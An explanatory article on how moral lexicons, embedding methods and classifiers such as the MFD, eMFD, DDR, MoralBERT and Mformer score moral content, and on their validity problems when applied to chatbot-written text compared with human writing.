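# Measuring the moral content of AI-generated text with instruments built for human writing

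## What does it mean to measure the moral content of a text?

The moral content of a text is the set of moral considerations it expresses, such as harm, fairness or loyalty. A speech that urges a crowd to punish traitors has plenty of moral content, whether or not the speech is morally good. Psychologists and political scientists measure moral content by computer because large collections of text, such as a million tweets, are impractical to code by hand. Their instruments include moral lexicons, which are lists of words sorted into moral categories, and classifiers, which learn from texts that people have labelled. Researchers built and tested most of these instruments on human writing, and many researchers now apply them to text written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The same score may mean different things for a sermon and a chatbot's reply.

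A woman wrote on Reddit that her husband monitors her phone, criticises her friendships and times her trips to the grocery store. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) compared the advice she got from people there with the advice of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The top human reply called the behaviour controlling and told her to start making an exit plan. The model's reply called her frustration "completely understandable" and suggested an open conversation about boundaries, and perhaps couples counselling.

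Suppose an instrument gives the chatbot's reply a high score for "care", the category for compassion and protection from harm. This example is hypothetical, since van Nuenen used word lists for advice style and computed no care score. A high score would be plausible, because the reply is warm throughout. But it could mean that the reply contains many sympathetic words, that a reader would find real concern for the woman's safety in it, or that the model somehow values her welfare. The score alone supports at most the first of these claims.

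A different scoring rule could even reverse the result. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) scored chatbot advice for care. They gave a range of models everyday dilemmas and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer favoured a particular action. In one dilemma, John's gentle dog has bitten a neighbour's child and caused serious injury. Advice to spare the dog counts against care, so a tender, anguished answer that ends with that advice would lower a model's care score. A word list would probably give the same answer a high care score.

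### Moral Foundations Theory

Many text instruments take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph put forward in 2004. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) proposes that human ancestors faced the same social problems for a very long time, that evolution left people prepared to learn certain moral reactions to them, and that culture then edits this "first draft". The paper compares the foundations to taste receptors, because every human tongue has the same few and cuisines still differ enormously.

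The original theory has five foundations, each with a virtue pole and a vice pole. A text can express a foundation through either pole, so praise of kindness and condemnation of cruelty both express care. A single event can involve all five foundations, as these invented remarks about the husband show.

| Foundation (virtue / vice) | Ancestral problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Care / harm | Protecting children | "He is hurting you, and you need somewhere safe to stay." |
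| Fairness / cheating | Gaining from two-way partnerships | "He reads your messages but keeps his own phone locked." |
| Loyalty / betrayal | Forming cohesive coalitions | "You stood by him when his family wouldn't, and he repays you by spying." |
| Authority / subversion | Getting on within hierarchies | "A wife should respect her husband's decisions." |
| Sanctity / degradation | Avoiding disease | "Marriage is sacred, and this defiles it." |

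The authority remark has moral content even though many readers would think it terrible advice. Graham and colleagues stress that their project is descriptive and takes no position on what is morally right.

Psychologists still dispute the number of foundations. Graham and colleagues wrote that they did not know how many there are, and that their list would probably change. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues have since used data from 25 populations to split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to contribution). In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) found that none of the earlier models fitted questionnaire answers adequately, but that a model with seven foundations fitted well.

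Evidence on whether the theory holds across cultures also conflicts. Atari and colleagues cite a 27-country study in which a short form of the theory's main questionnaire did not work the same way everywhere. But *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, which also used a short form, reports that the five-part structure holds across 30 societies. Some psychologists reject separate foundations altogether. Drawing on twelve studies, *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* attributes moral disagreement to different assumptions about who is vulnerable to harm.

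A researcher can use the five categories as a convenient way to sort text without believing in five innate systems, but the choice of categories still affects what the scores measure. An instrument with a single fairness category will score a demand for equal pay and a demand that pay follow merit as the same kind of concern. If the harm-based account is right, separate scores for care and sanctity may partly measure the same thing.

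### Vocabulary, perceived concerns and the author's values

The easiest thing to measure is the moral vocabulary in a text. Stecker and Hopp (2025), in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, describe scoring sentences with the original Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of 295 words. A sentence's score for a foundation is the share of its words that belong to that foundation, so one care word in a sentence of ten gives 0.1. This measures vocabulary with little room for error, but people seldom want to know about vocabulary itself. For example, the fairness remark in the table complains of a double standard without using one obviously moral word.

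Texts can also use the same vocabulary but convey different messages. In van Nuenen's data, four chatbots used terms such as "red flag" about as often as human advisers did, but recommended leaving far less often. The difference was largest on 153 posts where at least 70% of the qualifying human comments used language about leaving. On an index of leave-oriented language, the top human comments averaged 0.87, while the models averaged between 0.34 and 0.57.

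Most studies instead try to measure the moral concerns that readers perceive in a text, but readers differ. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 people to rate 30 social media posts each, for 5,211 posts in all. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values instead of the moral foundations, but the same problem applies to both. One post read "Not all disabilities are visible!" All its raters found universal concern in it and none found tradition, but they split over humility. Across the dataset, people agreed little with each other, and an off-the-shelf language model agreed with them even less.

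Epstein and colleagues treat much of this disagreement as information about the raters. They trained a model that adjusts its predictions to each person after a few calibration ratings, and people agreed with those predictions more than they agreed with other people. If that is right, the claim "this text expresses care" is incomplete until someone specifies the readers. A researcher may reasonably average over raters, but the average describes only that pool and can hide real disagreement among them.

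The most ambitious aim is to measure the values of whoever or whatever produced the text. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how strongly the wording of models' justifications leans towards each moral foundation. Models from xAI used the language of care and fairness less than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the paper takes this as further support for the view that models "rely on different moral foundations". Inferring values from wording is risky even with human authors, since a speechwriter can use the language of loyalty without feeling any, and for a language model the inference needs evidence from outside the text.

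### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the concept it is supposed to measure. No single test establishes it, so researchers collect several kinds of evidence. The kinds they need depend on which of these targets they want to measure.

Content validity concerns how fully an instrument covers what it is meant to measure. A care lexicon full of words for physical injury, but with none for surveillance or isolation, would miss much of what is wrong in the phone-monitoring case. Atari and colleagues accept a similar criticism of the theory itself, that it had left out concerns about equality.

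Two instruments meant to measure the same concept should produce scores that agree, a property called convergent validity. Instruments that score the moral content of text can lack it. Stecker and Hopp ran several instruments, all based on Moral Foundations Theory, on 810 party manifestos and got very different results. When they repeated an earlier study of party ideology, the choice of instrument could reverse the direction of an effect.

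Discriminant validity is the opposite requirement, that a score should not track things it isn't meant to measure. A care score, for example, could easily reflect positive tone. On van Nuenen's sentiment measure, the chatbots' advice averaged 0.84 and the human advice 0.13, so a care score that mostly tracked tone would rank the chatbots far ahead regardless of what they advised.

An instrument has criterion validity if its scores predict an outcome outside the instrument. A test of one extended moral dictionary, for example, used its scores to predict which news articles people shared. Jung and colleagues checked a related property, which they call ecological validity, by testing whether language models that endorsed a moral foundation on a questionnaire also gave advice in line with it. The correlations were weak or negative, which is a good reason not to assume that an instrument valid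 for humans is also valid for models.

All of this requires the instrument to be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. A word list easily meets this requirement because it always gives the same text the same score, but its scores can be consistently wrong.

### Measurement invariance

To compare human and model-written text, an instrument needs one more property. Texts with equal moral content should receive equal expected scores, whoever wrote them. The formal version is the statistician William Meredith's, from 1993, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply to human tests given to language models. Let X be the score, ξ the quantity that the score is meant to capture, and g the group. Measurement invariance holds if

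F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every value y and every group g, where F is the distribution of scores. Applied to text, this means that once the moral content is fixed, the identity of the writer gives no further information about the score. Equal expected scores follow from this, and they are enough for comparing averages.

A simple linear model shows how invariance can fail:

X = α + λξ + ε

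Here α is a baseline, λ is how strongly the score responds to moral content, and ε is random noise that averages out to zero. Suppose λ is 0.5 for all texts, but α is 0.1 for human replies and 0.3 for chatbot replies, because the chatbot opens every answer with stock sympathy. A human reply and a chatbot reply that both have a care content of 0.4 would then get expected scores of 0.3 and 0.5, and a researcher would report a difference in care where none exists. Comparisons among the chatbot's replies would still be valid, since they all share the same baseline. If λ also differed between human and chatbot replies, the false gap would grow or shrink with the moral content of the texts, and subtracting a constant would not remove it.

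Whether counting the stock sympathy is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the target is the moral content readers perceive, only their judgments can settle the question. The score should include the sympathy if readers take it as genuine concern for the woman, but the sympathy inflates the score if they skim past it as boilerplate.

Invariance has also failed between groups of humans. Atari and colleagues describe earlier work in which Iranians' and Americans' raw scores on the moral foundations questionnaire could not be compared directly, because the two populations answered the items in different patterns.

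Sühr and colleagues liken giving a language model a human personality test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may return a number although the robot has no pulse. The analogy is a strong objection to claims about a model's values, because the trait being measured, ξ, may not correspond to anything in the model. It is a much weaker objection to scoring the text itself, which has words and readers like any other text. Measurement invariance holds almost by definition for vocabulary, since a count treats the same word alike wherever it occurs. Whether it also holds for the moral concerns readers perceive in a text is an empirical question.

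### Accuracy measures

Studies of classifiers usually report how well the output matches human labels. Imagine 200 texts, of which human raters judged that 50 express care.

| | Raters: care present | Raters: care absent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags care | 40 | 30 |
| Classifier does not flag care | 10 | 120 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of texts expressing care that the classifier flags (here 40 out of 50, or 0.80). Specificity is the share of texts without care that it does not flag (120 out of 150, also 0.80). Precision is the share of flagged texts that express care (40 out of 70, or 0.57). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.67 here.

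Many classifiers give each text a score and flag the text only if it passes a threshold. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen text that expresses care scores higher than a randomly chosen text that doesn't, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

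Plain accuracy, the share of all texts that the classifier gets right, is 80% in this example, but a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 75%. Jung and colleagues report this kind of measure for GPT-4o, whose labels matched human ones 88% of the time on 100 answers. They attribute most of the mismatches to ambiguous answers, but the percentage doesn't separate missed cases from false alarms. All of these measures treat the raters' verdict as the truth, which is a strong assumption when raters disagree as much as Epstein and colleagues found.

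Precision and F1 also depend on how common the category is. Suppose we run the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on 200 chatbot replies, 150 of which express care. It correctly flags 120 of those 150 and wrongly flags 10 of the other 50. Precision rises from 0.57 to 0.92 and F1 from 0.67 to 0.86.

A change of this kind is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the texts an instrument was built on and the texts it is used on. Other forms do more damage because they change the instrument's sensitivity and specificity. A classifier that learned to recognise care from angry tweets about cruelty might miss it in a chatbot's calm prose, or it might flag every polite opening. A researcher can't predict which will happen from the classifier's results on the tweets.

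## How do word lists and classifiers turn a text into a moral score?

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman whose husband monitors her phone, "You don't have to suffer; protecting your peace is reasonable." A lexicon method scores this sentence by looking up its words in a list. An embedding method represents the sentence's meaning as a row of numbers, called a vector, and measures how close it is to a vector for care. A classifier estimates how likely people would be to label the sentence as expressing care. All three methods usually return a number between 0 and 1, but a care score of 0.3 means something different for each.

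### Counting words

Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek built the original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) for *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009). They chose its words by hand, from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues. Many entries are stems ("venerat\*" covers "venerated" and "veneration"), so the list's size is hard to state. Stecker and Hopp put it at 295 words. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives 325 entries, or 591 words with all the forms written out.

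A foundation's score is usually the share of words in the text that match its entries. The chatbot's sentence has ten words if "don't" counts as one. In the MFD, "suffer", "protecting" and "peace" match care entries, and "reasonable" matches a fairness entry. The sentence therefore scores 0.3 for care, 0.1 for fairness and 0 for the other foundations.

Small decisions in preparing the text can change these numbers a lot. Stecker and Hopp removed stop words, very common words such as "you" and "to". Doing that here leaves only the four moral words, and if the analyst divides by the number of words left, the care score rises from 0.3 to 0.75. Two studies can therefore use the same dictionary and still produce scores that aren't comparable.

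The count also ignores word order and how words relate to each other, an approach that computer scientists call a bag of words. Another ten-word reply, "You have to suffer, and protecting your peace isn't reasonable," gives the opposite advice but contains the same four moral words and gets the same scores. Splitting care into its virtue and vice poles would not distinguish the replies, because "peace" and "protecting" would count as virtue and "suffer" as vice in both.

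The dictionary's creators first tested it on sermons, using a word-counting program called LIWC to compare those from Unitarian and Baptist churches. They expected liberals to favour care and fairness and conservatives to draw on all five foundations more evenly, and they report that pattern across the paper's four studies. This result is decent evidence that the counts reflect real differences between groups. It is much weaker evidence that the score for any single text is accurate, because the dictionary could score a large share of the sermons wrongly and still show an average difference between the two denominations.

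Jeremy Frimer and colleagues released a larger version, MFD 2.0, in 2019. They began with a few typical words for each foundation and searched for similar words with word2vec, a program that learns which words appear in similar contexts. They then chose by hand which candidates to keep, ending up with about 2,100 words. The list spells out inflected forms instead of using stems, but it misses some. For instance, Nguyen and colleagues found "deify" in it but not "deified".

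Some entries in MFD 2.0 would affect the score of almost any text about family life. It lists "mother" under care, "father" under authority and "wife" under loyalty. When Nguyen and colleagues used it to score 6,800 Reddit posts about family, posts that mentioned a father scored higher on authority and lower on care than those that mentioned a mother. A chatbot that wrote "as a wife, you have every right to privacy" would raise its loyalty score without saying anything about loyalty.

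To validate the new list, Frimer and colleagues asked crowd workers to write essays about particular foundations. This is a fairly easy test, because someone told to write about loyalty will probably use words like "loyal" and "betray", whereas an everyday complaint may contain no such words.

### Weighting words

Both dictionaries treat every entry for a foundation as equally relevant. Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*, argue that words differ in how strongly they suggest a moral concern, and that lists a few experts draw up deliberately may miss the quick intuitions of ordinary readers. They had a crowd of Americans read online news articles from November 2016 to January 2017. They assigned each reader one foundation per article and asked them to highlight the passages that seemed to reflect it.

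The weight of a word w for a foundation f is

weight(w, f) = (times readers assigned f highlighted w) / (times readers assigned f saw w)

In the paper's hypothetical example, readers looking for care see "kill" 500 times and highlight it 400 times, which gives the word a care weight of 0.8. Nguyen and colleagues report that the actual care weight of "suffer" is 0.32.

The 557 people who finished the task produced 63,958 highlights. Hopp and colleagues discarded work by hurried annotators, very short highlights and other unsuitable data, which left 36,011 highlights from 991 articles. They kept words that appeared in at least five highlights for some foundation and that annotators had seen at least ten times. The result was 3,270 words, each with five weights. Each word also has five sentiment values, which replace the virtue and vice lists. These range from −1 to 1 and give the average tone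 of the highlights the word appeared in, as scored by VADER, a general tool for measuring how positive or negative a text is.

Because people highlighted whole passages, every content word in a passage got some credit. The words with the highest care weights include "tortured" and "cruel", but also "pocket" and "drivers". The weights also reflect when the articles were written. "Rigged" ranks near the top for both fairness and sanctity, and "swamp" near the top for sanctity. Both words were common in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, when he promised to "drain the swamp". If a chatbot used the word "swamp" in gardening advice, a reader would not see a concern for sanctity in it.

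To score a text, the eMFD's software averages the weights of the words it finds in the dictionary:

score(f) = (1/m) × Σ weight(w, f)

where m is the number of matching words. Suppose all four moral words in the chatbot's sentence match. "Suffer" has its real weight of 0.32, and the others have the invented weights 0.25 for "protecting", 0.15 for "peace" and 0.08 for "reasonable". The care score is then 0.80 / 4, or 0.20.

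The eMFD divides by the number of matches, while the MFD divides by the total number of words. If the chatbot added thirty words that appear in neither dictionary, its MFD care score would fall from 0.3 to 0.075, but its eMFD score would stay at 0.20. A long reply in which "suffer" was the only match would score 0.32 on the eMFD, higher than the original sentence. So an MFD score measures how often care words occur, while an eMFD score measures how strongly the matching words suggest care on average.

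Hopp and colleagues tested the eMFD on 1,985 articles held back from the readers. Breitbart's articles scored higher on loyalty and authority, and The Huffington Post's scored higher on care and fairness, as the theory predicts. Articles about killing had higher care scores, with a correlation of 0.36, but the harm words of the original MFD did just as well at 0.37. The eMFD improved most clearly on the older dictionaries in predicting how often people shared 1,607 of the articles on Facebook, explaining about four times as much of the variation. The researchers did not ask readers in any of these tests whether an article expressed the concern it had scored highly on.

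The eMFD is also less independent of the original, expert-compiled MFD than its method suggests. Hopp and colleagues excluded articles that contained no MFD words, to concentrate the moral material. The crowd could therefore add new words only from articles that already contained at least one word from the MFD.

Oscar Araque, Lorenzo Gatti and Kyriaki Kalimeri published the MoralStrength lexicon in 2020 and tested it on labelled tweets. It extends the MFD to roughly a thousand word roots, and its weights come from crowd workers, who rated each root from 1 (strongly vice) to 9 (strongly virtue). A low care score signals harm, so a text full of both kindness and cruelty can average out near the middle, as a bland text would.

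Musa Malik, Frederic Hopp and colleagues built the extended Morality-as-Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD) in much the same way as the eMFD, from passages that crowd annotators highlighted in news articles. They based it on a different theory, in which the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The theory has seven categories: family, group loyalty, reciprocity, bravery, deference, fairness and property. It has no general category for care, so the chatbot's concern for the woman would have no obvious place in the results.

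### Comparing vectors

A word that isn't in a lexicon gets no credit, even if it is close in meaning to one that is. Distributed Dictionary Representation (DDR), which Justin Garten and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids this problem with word embeddings. An embedding assigns each word a vector, which is a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Nguyen and colleagues used vectors of 200 numbers, learned from 27 billion words and symbols on Twitter.

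The researcher picks a few seed words for each foundation and averages their vectors. For care, Nguyen and colleagues used "kindness", "compassion", "nurture", "empathy", "suffer", "cruel", "hurt" and "harm". Averaging the vectors of all the words in the text gives a second vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

s(d, f) = (c_d · c_f) / (‖c_d‖ ‖c_f‖)

Here c_d and c_f are the average vectors of the document and the foundation. The dot product in the numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bars in the denominator stand for a vector's length. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine can range from −1 to 1.

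Under DDR, the chatbot could replace "suffer" with "endure this" and still get some credit for care. But DDR gives every text a score, even a weather report, and the scores are informative only when compared between texts. A cosine of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of the text is moral. The averaging also discards word order, so the kind reply and its cruel reversal would have very similar vectors.

Contextualized Construct Representation (CCR), by Mohammad Atari, Ali Omrani and Morteza Dehghani, also compares two vectors by their cosine, but it computes both vectors differently. A language model encodes the text as a whole, so the vector can reflect negation and word order. The researcher encodes items from a psychological questionnaire instead of seed words. One item on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire reads "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue", and the chatbot's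 sentence would probably have a vector fairly close to that item's.

An advantage of CCR is that psychologists have already tested the questionnaire. CCR's creators also checked whether its scores tracked writers' own questionnaire answers. However, the items are declarations of principle, so a text could resemble them because it shares their moral concern or because it is also a general statement about virtue. Practical advice to leave a controlling husband might express as much care as such a statement but resemble the items less.

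### The texts people labelled

Classifiers need labeled examples, and most of the examples used for moral foundations come from three collections. The best known is the *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (MFTC), which Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues published in 2020. It contains 35,108 tweets on seven subjects, including Black Lives Matter, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo and the 2016 US election. At least three trained annotators read each tweet and marked which of ten virtues and vices it expressed, if any.

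All 13 annotators were undergraduates at the University of Southern California, and ten described themselves as at least slightly liberal. They often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.16 for purity to 0.46 for harm. A version that adjusts for rare categories ranged from 0.62 to 0.91, and Hoover and colleagues consider agreement reasonably high on that basis. But when few tweets mention purity, annotators can agree most of the time by leaving purity unmarked. The high figure for purity is therefore weak evidence that they recognised the same tweets as expressing it.

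Moral content was too rare for random sampling, so Hoover and colleagues used DDR to select the tweets. For each subject, they took the 500 tweets that scored highest on each virtue and vice, and added about 500 with scores near zero. Tweets that expressed a moral concern in unusual words were less likely to be selected, so a classifier trained on the corpus gets fewer examples of them.

Hoover and colleagues also used the corpus to compare older instruments against human labels. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each instrument to separate moral tweets from non-moral ones. The F1 score was 0.61 with word counts from the MFD, 0.66 with MFD 2.0 and 0.71 with DDR. A neural network trained directly on the tweets reached 0.80.

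DDR did far worse when Nguyen and colleagues used its cosines directly as scores, without a classifier. On their combined test set of tweets, news and Reddit comments, the AUC was between 0.51 and 0.59, little better than chance. The two studies used different texts and measures, but the contrast suggests that a classifier can extract useful information from DDR's output that is not apparent in the raw cosines. Anyone scoring chatbot replies with DDR therefore has to choose between using the cosines directly and feeding DDR's output to a classifier.

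The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus (MFRC), which Jackson Trager and colleagues released in 2022, covers about 16,000 comments from 12 forums on US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. One of the forums gives relationship advice, so the MFRC is the closest of the three collections to the woman's post. The corpus's 27 annotators marked equality and proportionality separately, but they did not record whether a comment expressed a virtue or a vice.

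The news corpus is the set of articles used to build the eMFD. Nguyen and colleagues split the articles into about 34,000 sentences and labeled a sentence with a foundation if a reader had highlighted any part of it. This rule makes some labels doubtful, because a highlight that runs one word too far can cause a neutral sentence to be labeled as moral.

Researchers must also decide what to do when annotators disagree, and this decision changes what a classifier learns. One tweet in the MFTC claims that someone is engineering a race war in America. Two annotators labelled it as harm, and a third chose care and fairness. Under the usual majority rule, a label counts if at least half of the annotators chose it, so the tweet is labelled only as harm. Nguyen and colleagues count a foundation as present if even one annotator chose it, so they label the tweet as both care (which includes harm) and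 fairness.

Majority labels mark care or harm in at most 16% of the tweets in the corpus, while the one-annotator rule marks them in 41%. Nguyen and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that annotators are more likely to overlook a moral concern than to imagine one, and that the rule leaves more examples to learn from. That seems reasonable for training data, but "contains care" then means that at least one annotator saw care in the text, even if most did not.

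### Training a classifier

Most moral classifiers start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or from its successor RoBERTa. BERT first learns general patterns of language from a large body of text. It processes the words on both sides of each word at once (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*). It can therefore represent "peace" differently in "your peace" and "peace treaty". To fine-tune the model, researchers add a small output layer, feed in labelled texts and adjust the model's weights so that its predictions match the labels more closely.

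For *MoralBERT*, Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model for each virtue and each vice. They used tweets from the MFTC, Reddit comments from the MFRC and 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination. For the tweets and Reddit comments, they used labels that at least half of the annotators supported. Where they had the labels, they also trained models for liberty and oppression, which were added to the theory later. A single model that predicted all the labels at once did markedly worse.

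The Reddit corpus doesn't separate virtues from vices, so Preniqi and colleagues used VADER's sentiment scores to do so. Whether a Reddit comment about care counts towards "care" or "harm" therefore depends partly on how positive it sounds. The eMFD also uses VADER for this. Tone is a poor guide here, because "I'm so sorry, this is awful and frightening" is a compassionate thing to say to the woman but uses mostly negative words.

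Another version of MoralBERT is designed to reduce the platform's influence on its scores. During training, an extra component predicts whether each text came from Twitter, Reddit or Facebook, and the training procedure adjusts the main model to make that prediction harder. This is meant to make the model rely on signs of moral content that all the platforms share. However, the method can only remove differences between the platforms in the training data, which includes no chatbot text.

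Preniqi and colleagues held back a fifth of the data for testing. In this test, their classifier averaged an F1 of 0.48 across the ten original virtues and vices, compared with 0.26 for the MoralStrength lexicon. It did best on loyalty (0.64) and worst on degradation (0.25). An F1 of 0.48 still means many missed cases, false alarms or both, even on the kinds of text the classifier was trained on. Accuracy was lower on text from a platform left out of training.

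Nguyen and colleagues built Mformer, a classifier consisting of five RoBERTa models, one per foundation, with virtue and vice merged. They fine-tuned it on 87,135 examples from Twitter, Reddit and the news corpus, and held back a tenth for testing. Its AUC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for every foundation, well above the word lists. It did best on tweets, with an AUC of up to 0.91, and worst on news sentences, at 0.71 to 0.75. The lower news scores may be due to the way the highlights were turned into labels. On four other datasets, without further training, Mformer had the highest AUC of all the methods in nearly every comparison.

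These classifiers were trained on short texts. Mformer's training examples average 27 tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks), about the length of two sentences. Mformer can process at most 510 tokens of a text, and MoralBERT's training texts were cut off after 150. An analyst scoring a long chatbot reply with such a model has to split the reply up or lose the end, which may contain the advice.

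ME2-BERT, by Zangari, Greco and colleagues, also uses the events and emotions in a text. They trained it on *E2MoCase* (2024), a dataset of news articles about high-profile legal cases, and tested it on human-labelled texts from other sources. The moral labels in E2MoCase came from existing models. The acknowledgements in *E2MoCase* thank Kalimeri, who worked on MoralStrength and MoralBERT, for the MoralBERT models and training data. If MoralBERT supplied the labels, as this suggests, ME2-BERT learned in part to reproduce another classifier's judgments, including its mistakes.

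### From a probability to a label

MoralBERT and Mformer both compute two raw numbers for each text, one for "absent" and one for "present". A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(present) = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁))

where z₁ is the raw number for "present" and z₀ the one for "absent". Suppose, purely for illustration, that a care classifier gives the chatbot's sentence z₁ = 1.2 and z₀ = 0.2. The probability is then 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the sentence counts as expressing care.

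At best, the 0.73 estimates how often texts like this one got the label "care" in the training data, not how much care the sentence contains. A plain remark that any reader would recognise as mildly caring could score 0.99, and a passionate but ambiguous one 0.6. For Mformer, the score at best estimates the chance that at least one annotator would have seen care in the text. For MoralBERT, it would estimate the chance that at least half would have, but a further complication prevents that reading.

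Because moral labels are rare, Preniqi and colleagues made mistakes on rare classes count for more in training. They weighted each class by N/N_c, where N is the number of training texts and N_c the number in that class. This stops a model from doing well by always answering "absent", but it also inflates the probabilities. If N₁ texts express care and N₀ don't, a perfectly trained model will output

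odds(output) = odds(true) × N₀/N₁

Suppose 10% of the training texts express care, so that N₀/N₁ is 9. If a text has a true probability of 10%, its odds are 1 to 9, and the model will output odds of 1 to 1, or 0.5. An output of 0.73 corresponds to a true probability of only about 23%. This doesn't affect how texts are ranked, since their order stays the same. But if a researcher averages the outputs over a thousand chatbot replies and reports the result as the share that express care, the figure will be much too high.

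The threshold can matter as much as the model. In a study of moral arguments on Reddit, Nguyen and colleagues counted a foundation as present only in the 20% of posts, and the 20% of comments, that scored highest on it. They accepted missing some cases in order to have few false alarms. If the same rule put the cut-off at 0.90 in a collection of advice, the chatbot's sentence, which scored 0.73, would no longer count as expressing care.

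This rule can identify which comments in a collection lean most towards care. It cannot measure how common care is, because it always labels 20% of the comments as care. A researcher who applied it separately to human and chatbot replies would find care equally common in both, whatever the replies said. Setting one cut-off for the combined collection avoids that problem, but it still assumes that the classifier's scores mean the same thing for both kinds of writer.

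The table lists what each instrument's creators built it from and how they first tested it. Several tested their instrument on the same kind of text they had built it from.

| Instrument | Source texts or words | Output scale | Original validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFD | Words chosen by experts | Share of words, 0 to 1 | Unitarian and Baptist sermons |
| MFD 2.0 | Experts' words, expanded with word2vec | Share of words, 0 to 1 | Essays written about set foundations |
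| eMFD | Crowd highlights of US news | Average weight, 0 to 1; sentiment, −1 to 1 | Held-back news: outlets, topics and Facebook shares |
| MoralStrength | MFD words, expanded and rated by a crowd | 1 (vice) to 9 (virtue) | Labelled tweets |
| eMACD | Crowd highlights of news | Average weight, 0 to 1, for seven categories | COVID-19 news |
| DDR | Seed words and a general word embedding | Cosine, −1 to 1 | Labelled texts, including tweets about Hurricane Sandy |
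| CCR | Questionnaire items and a sentence encoder | Cosine, −1 to 1 | Writers' own questionnaire answers |
| MoralBERT | Labelled tweets, Reddit comments and Facebook posts | Probability, 0 to 1, for each virtue and vice | Held-back posts, and each platform in turn left out of training |
| Mformer | Labelled tweets, Reddit comments and news sentences | Probability, 0 to 1, for each foundation | Held-back examples and four other datasets |
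| ME2-BERT | News on legal cases, labelled by models | Probability, 0 to 1, for each foundation | Human-labelled texts from other sources |

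## Do the instruments agree when they score human writing?

Each instrument's creators tested it on texts they chose, and most reported success. Those successes don't show whether the instruments would agree about the same text. If a word list ranks one election manifesto above another for care and a classifier reverses the order, at least one of them is probably wrong about human writing, and we shouldn't assume that either is accurate on chatbot writing.

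### Mixed results from politics

According to Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues (2025) in *Moral reckoning*, the MFD's creators first tried it on convention speeches by Republican and Democratic candidates and found little distinctive moral content. They turned to sermons instead, because sermons openly discuss how to live. The sermon result became the standard evidence for the dictionary, but other researchers still applied the dictionary to politics.

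In 2020 Jeremy Frimer, who had led the work on MFD 2.0, published two replications and six extensions of the sermon analysis. The texts he analyzed included State of the Union addresses, speeches in Congress and party platforms. *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites* (Wang and Inbar, 2020) reports that the links between ideology and moral language in these political texts were inconsistent and depended on which dictionary he used.

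Some of the inconsistency may come from the way politicians talk. Kraft and Klemmensen (2023), in *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, applied MFD 2.0 to 349 American and British speeches, the oldest from 1932, and found none of the systematic party differences the theory predicts. They then removed the moral words and compared the sentences around them. British parties used fairness words in clearly different contexts, and there was weaker evidence that American parties did the same with loyalty words. In the 2016 presidential debates, for example, Hillary Clinton wanted the wealthy to pay their fair share of tax, while Donald Trump wanted NATO members to pay their fair share for defence. MFD 2.0 lists "share" under care, so the word raises both candidates' care scores by the same amount. Most readers would probably see both statements as appeals to fairness.

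Parties may also change their moral language depending on the issue. Husson (2024), in *Broadening the study of morality in multiparty settings through a novel dictionary*, applied translated versions of the MFD to manifestos from 31 elections in nine European countries. Ideology explained how parties used some foundations, but their use of others depended on the issue. So when two studies of politicians disagree, the cause could be the texts, the politics or the instrument, and comparing the published results can't show which.

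### Six instruments on the same manifestos

Stecker and Hopp removed that ambiguity by scoring the same texts with every instrument. They used 810 manifestos from 324 parties in 29 countries, containing 961,455 sentences originally in English, Spanish, German or Dutch. For the main comparison, they used English versions of all the manifestos. They ran the MFD, MFD 2.0, the eMFD, DDR, CCR and MoralBERT on each sentence, scored the virtue and vice of every foundation separately, and averaged the scores over each manifesto. Hopp had led the work on the eMFD, so one of the instruments he was testing was his own.

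The raw averages range from 0.04 for MoralBERT to 0.43 for DDR, but a probability and a cosine aren't comparable. What matters is whether the instruments put the manifestos in the same order. Stecker and Hopp measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares the two rankings one pair of manifestos at a time:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs that both instruments put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders, ignoring ties. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical. A tau of 0 means the instruments order half of the pairs the same way, as two random rankings would on average.

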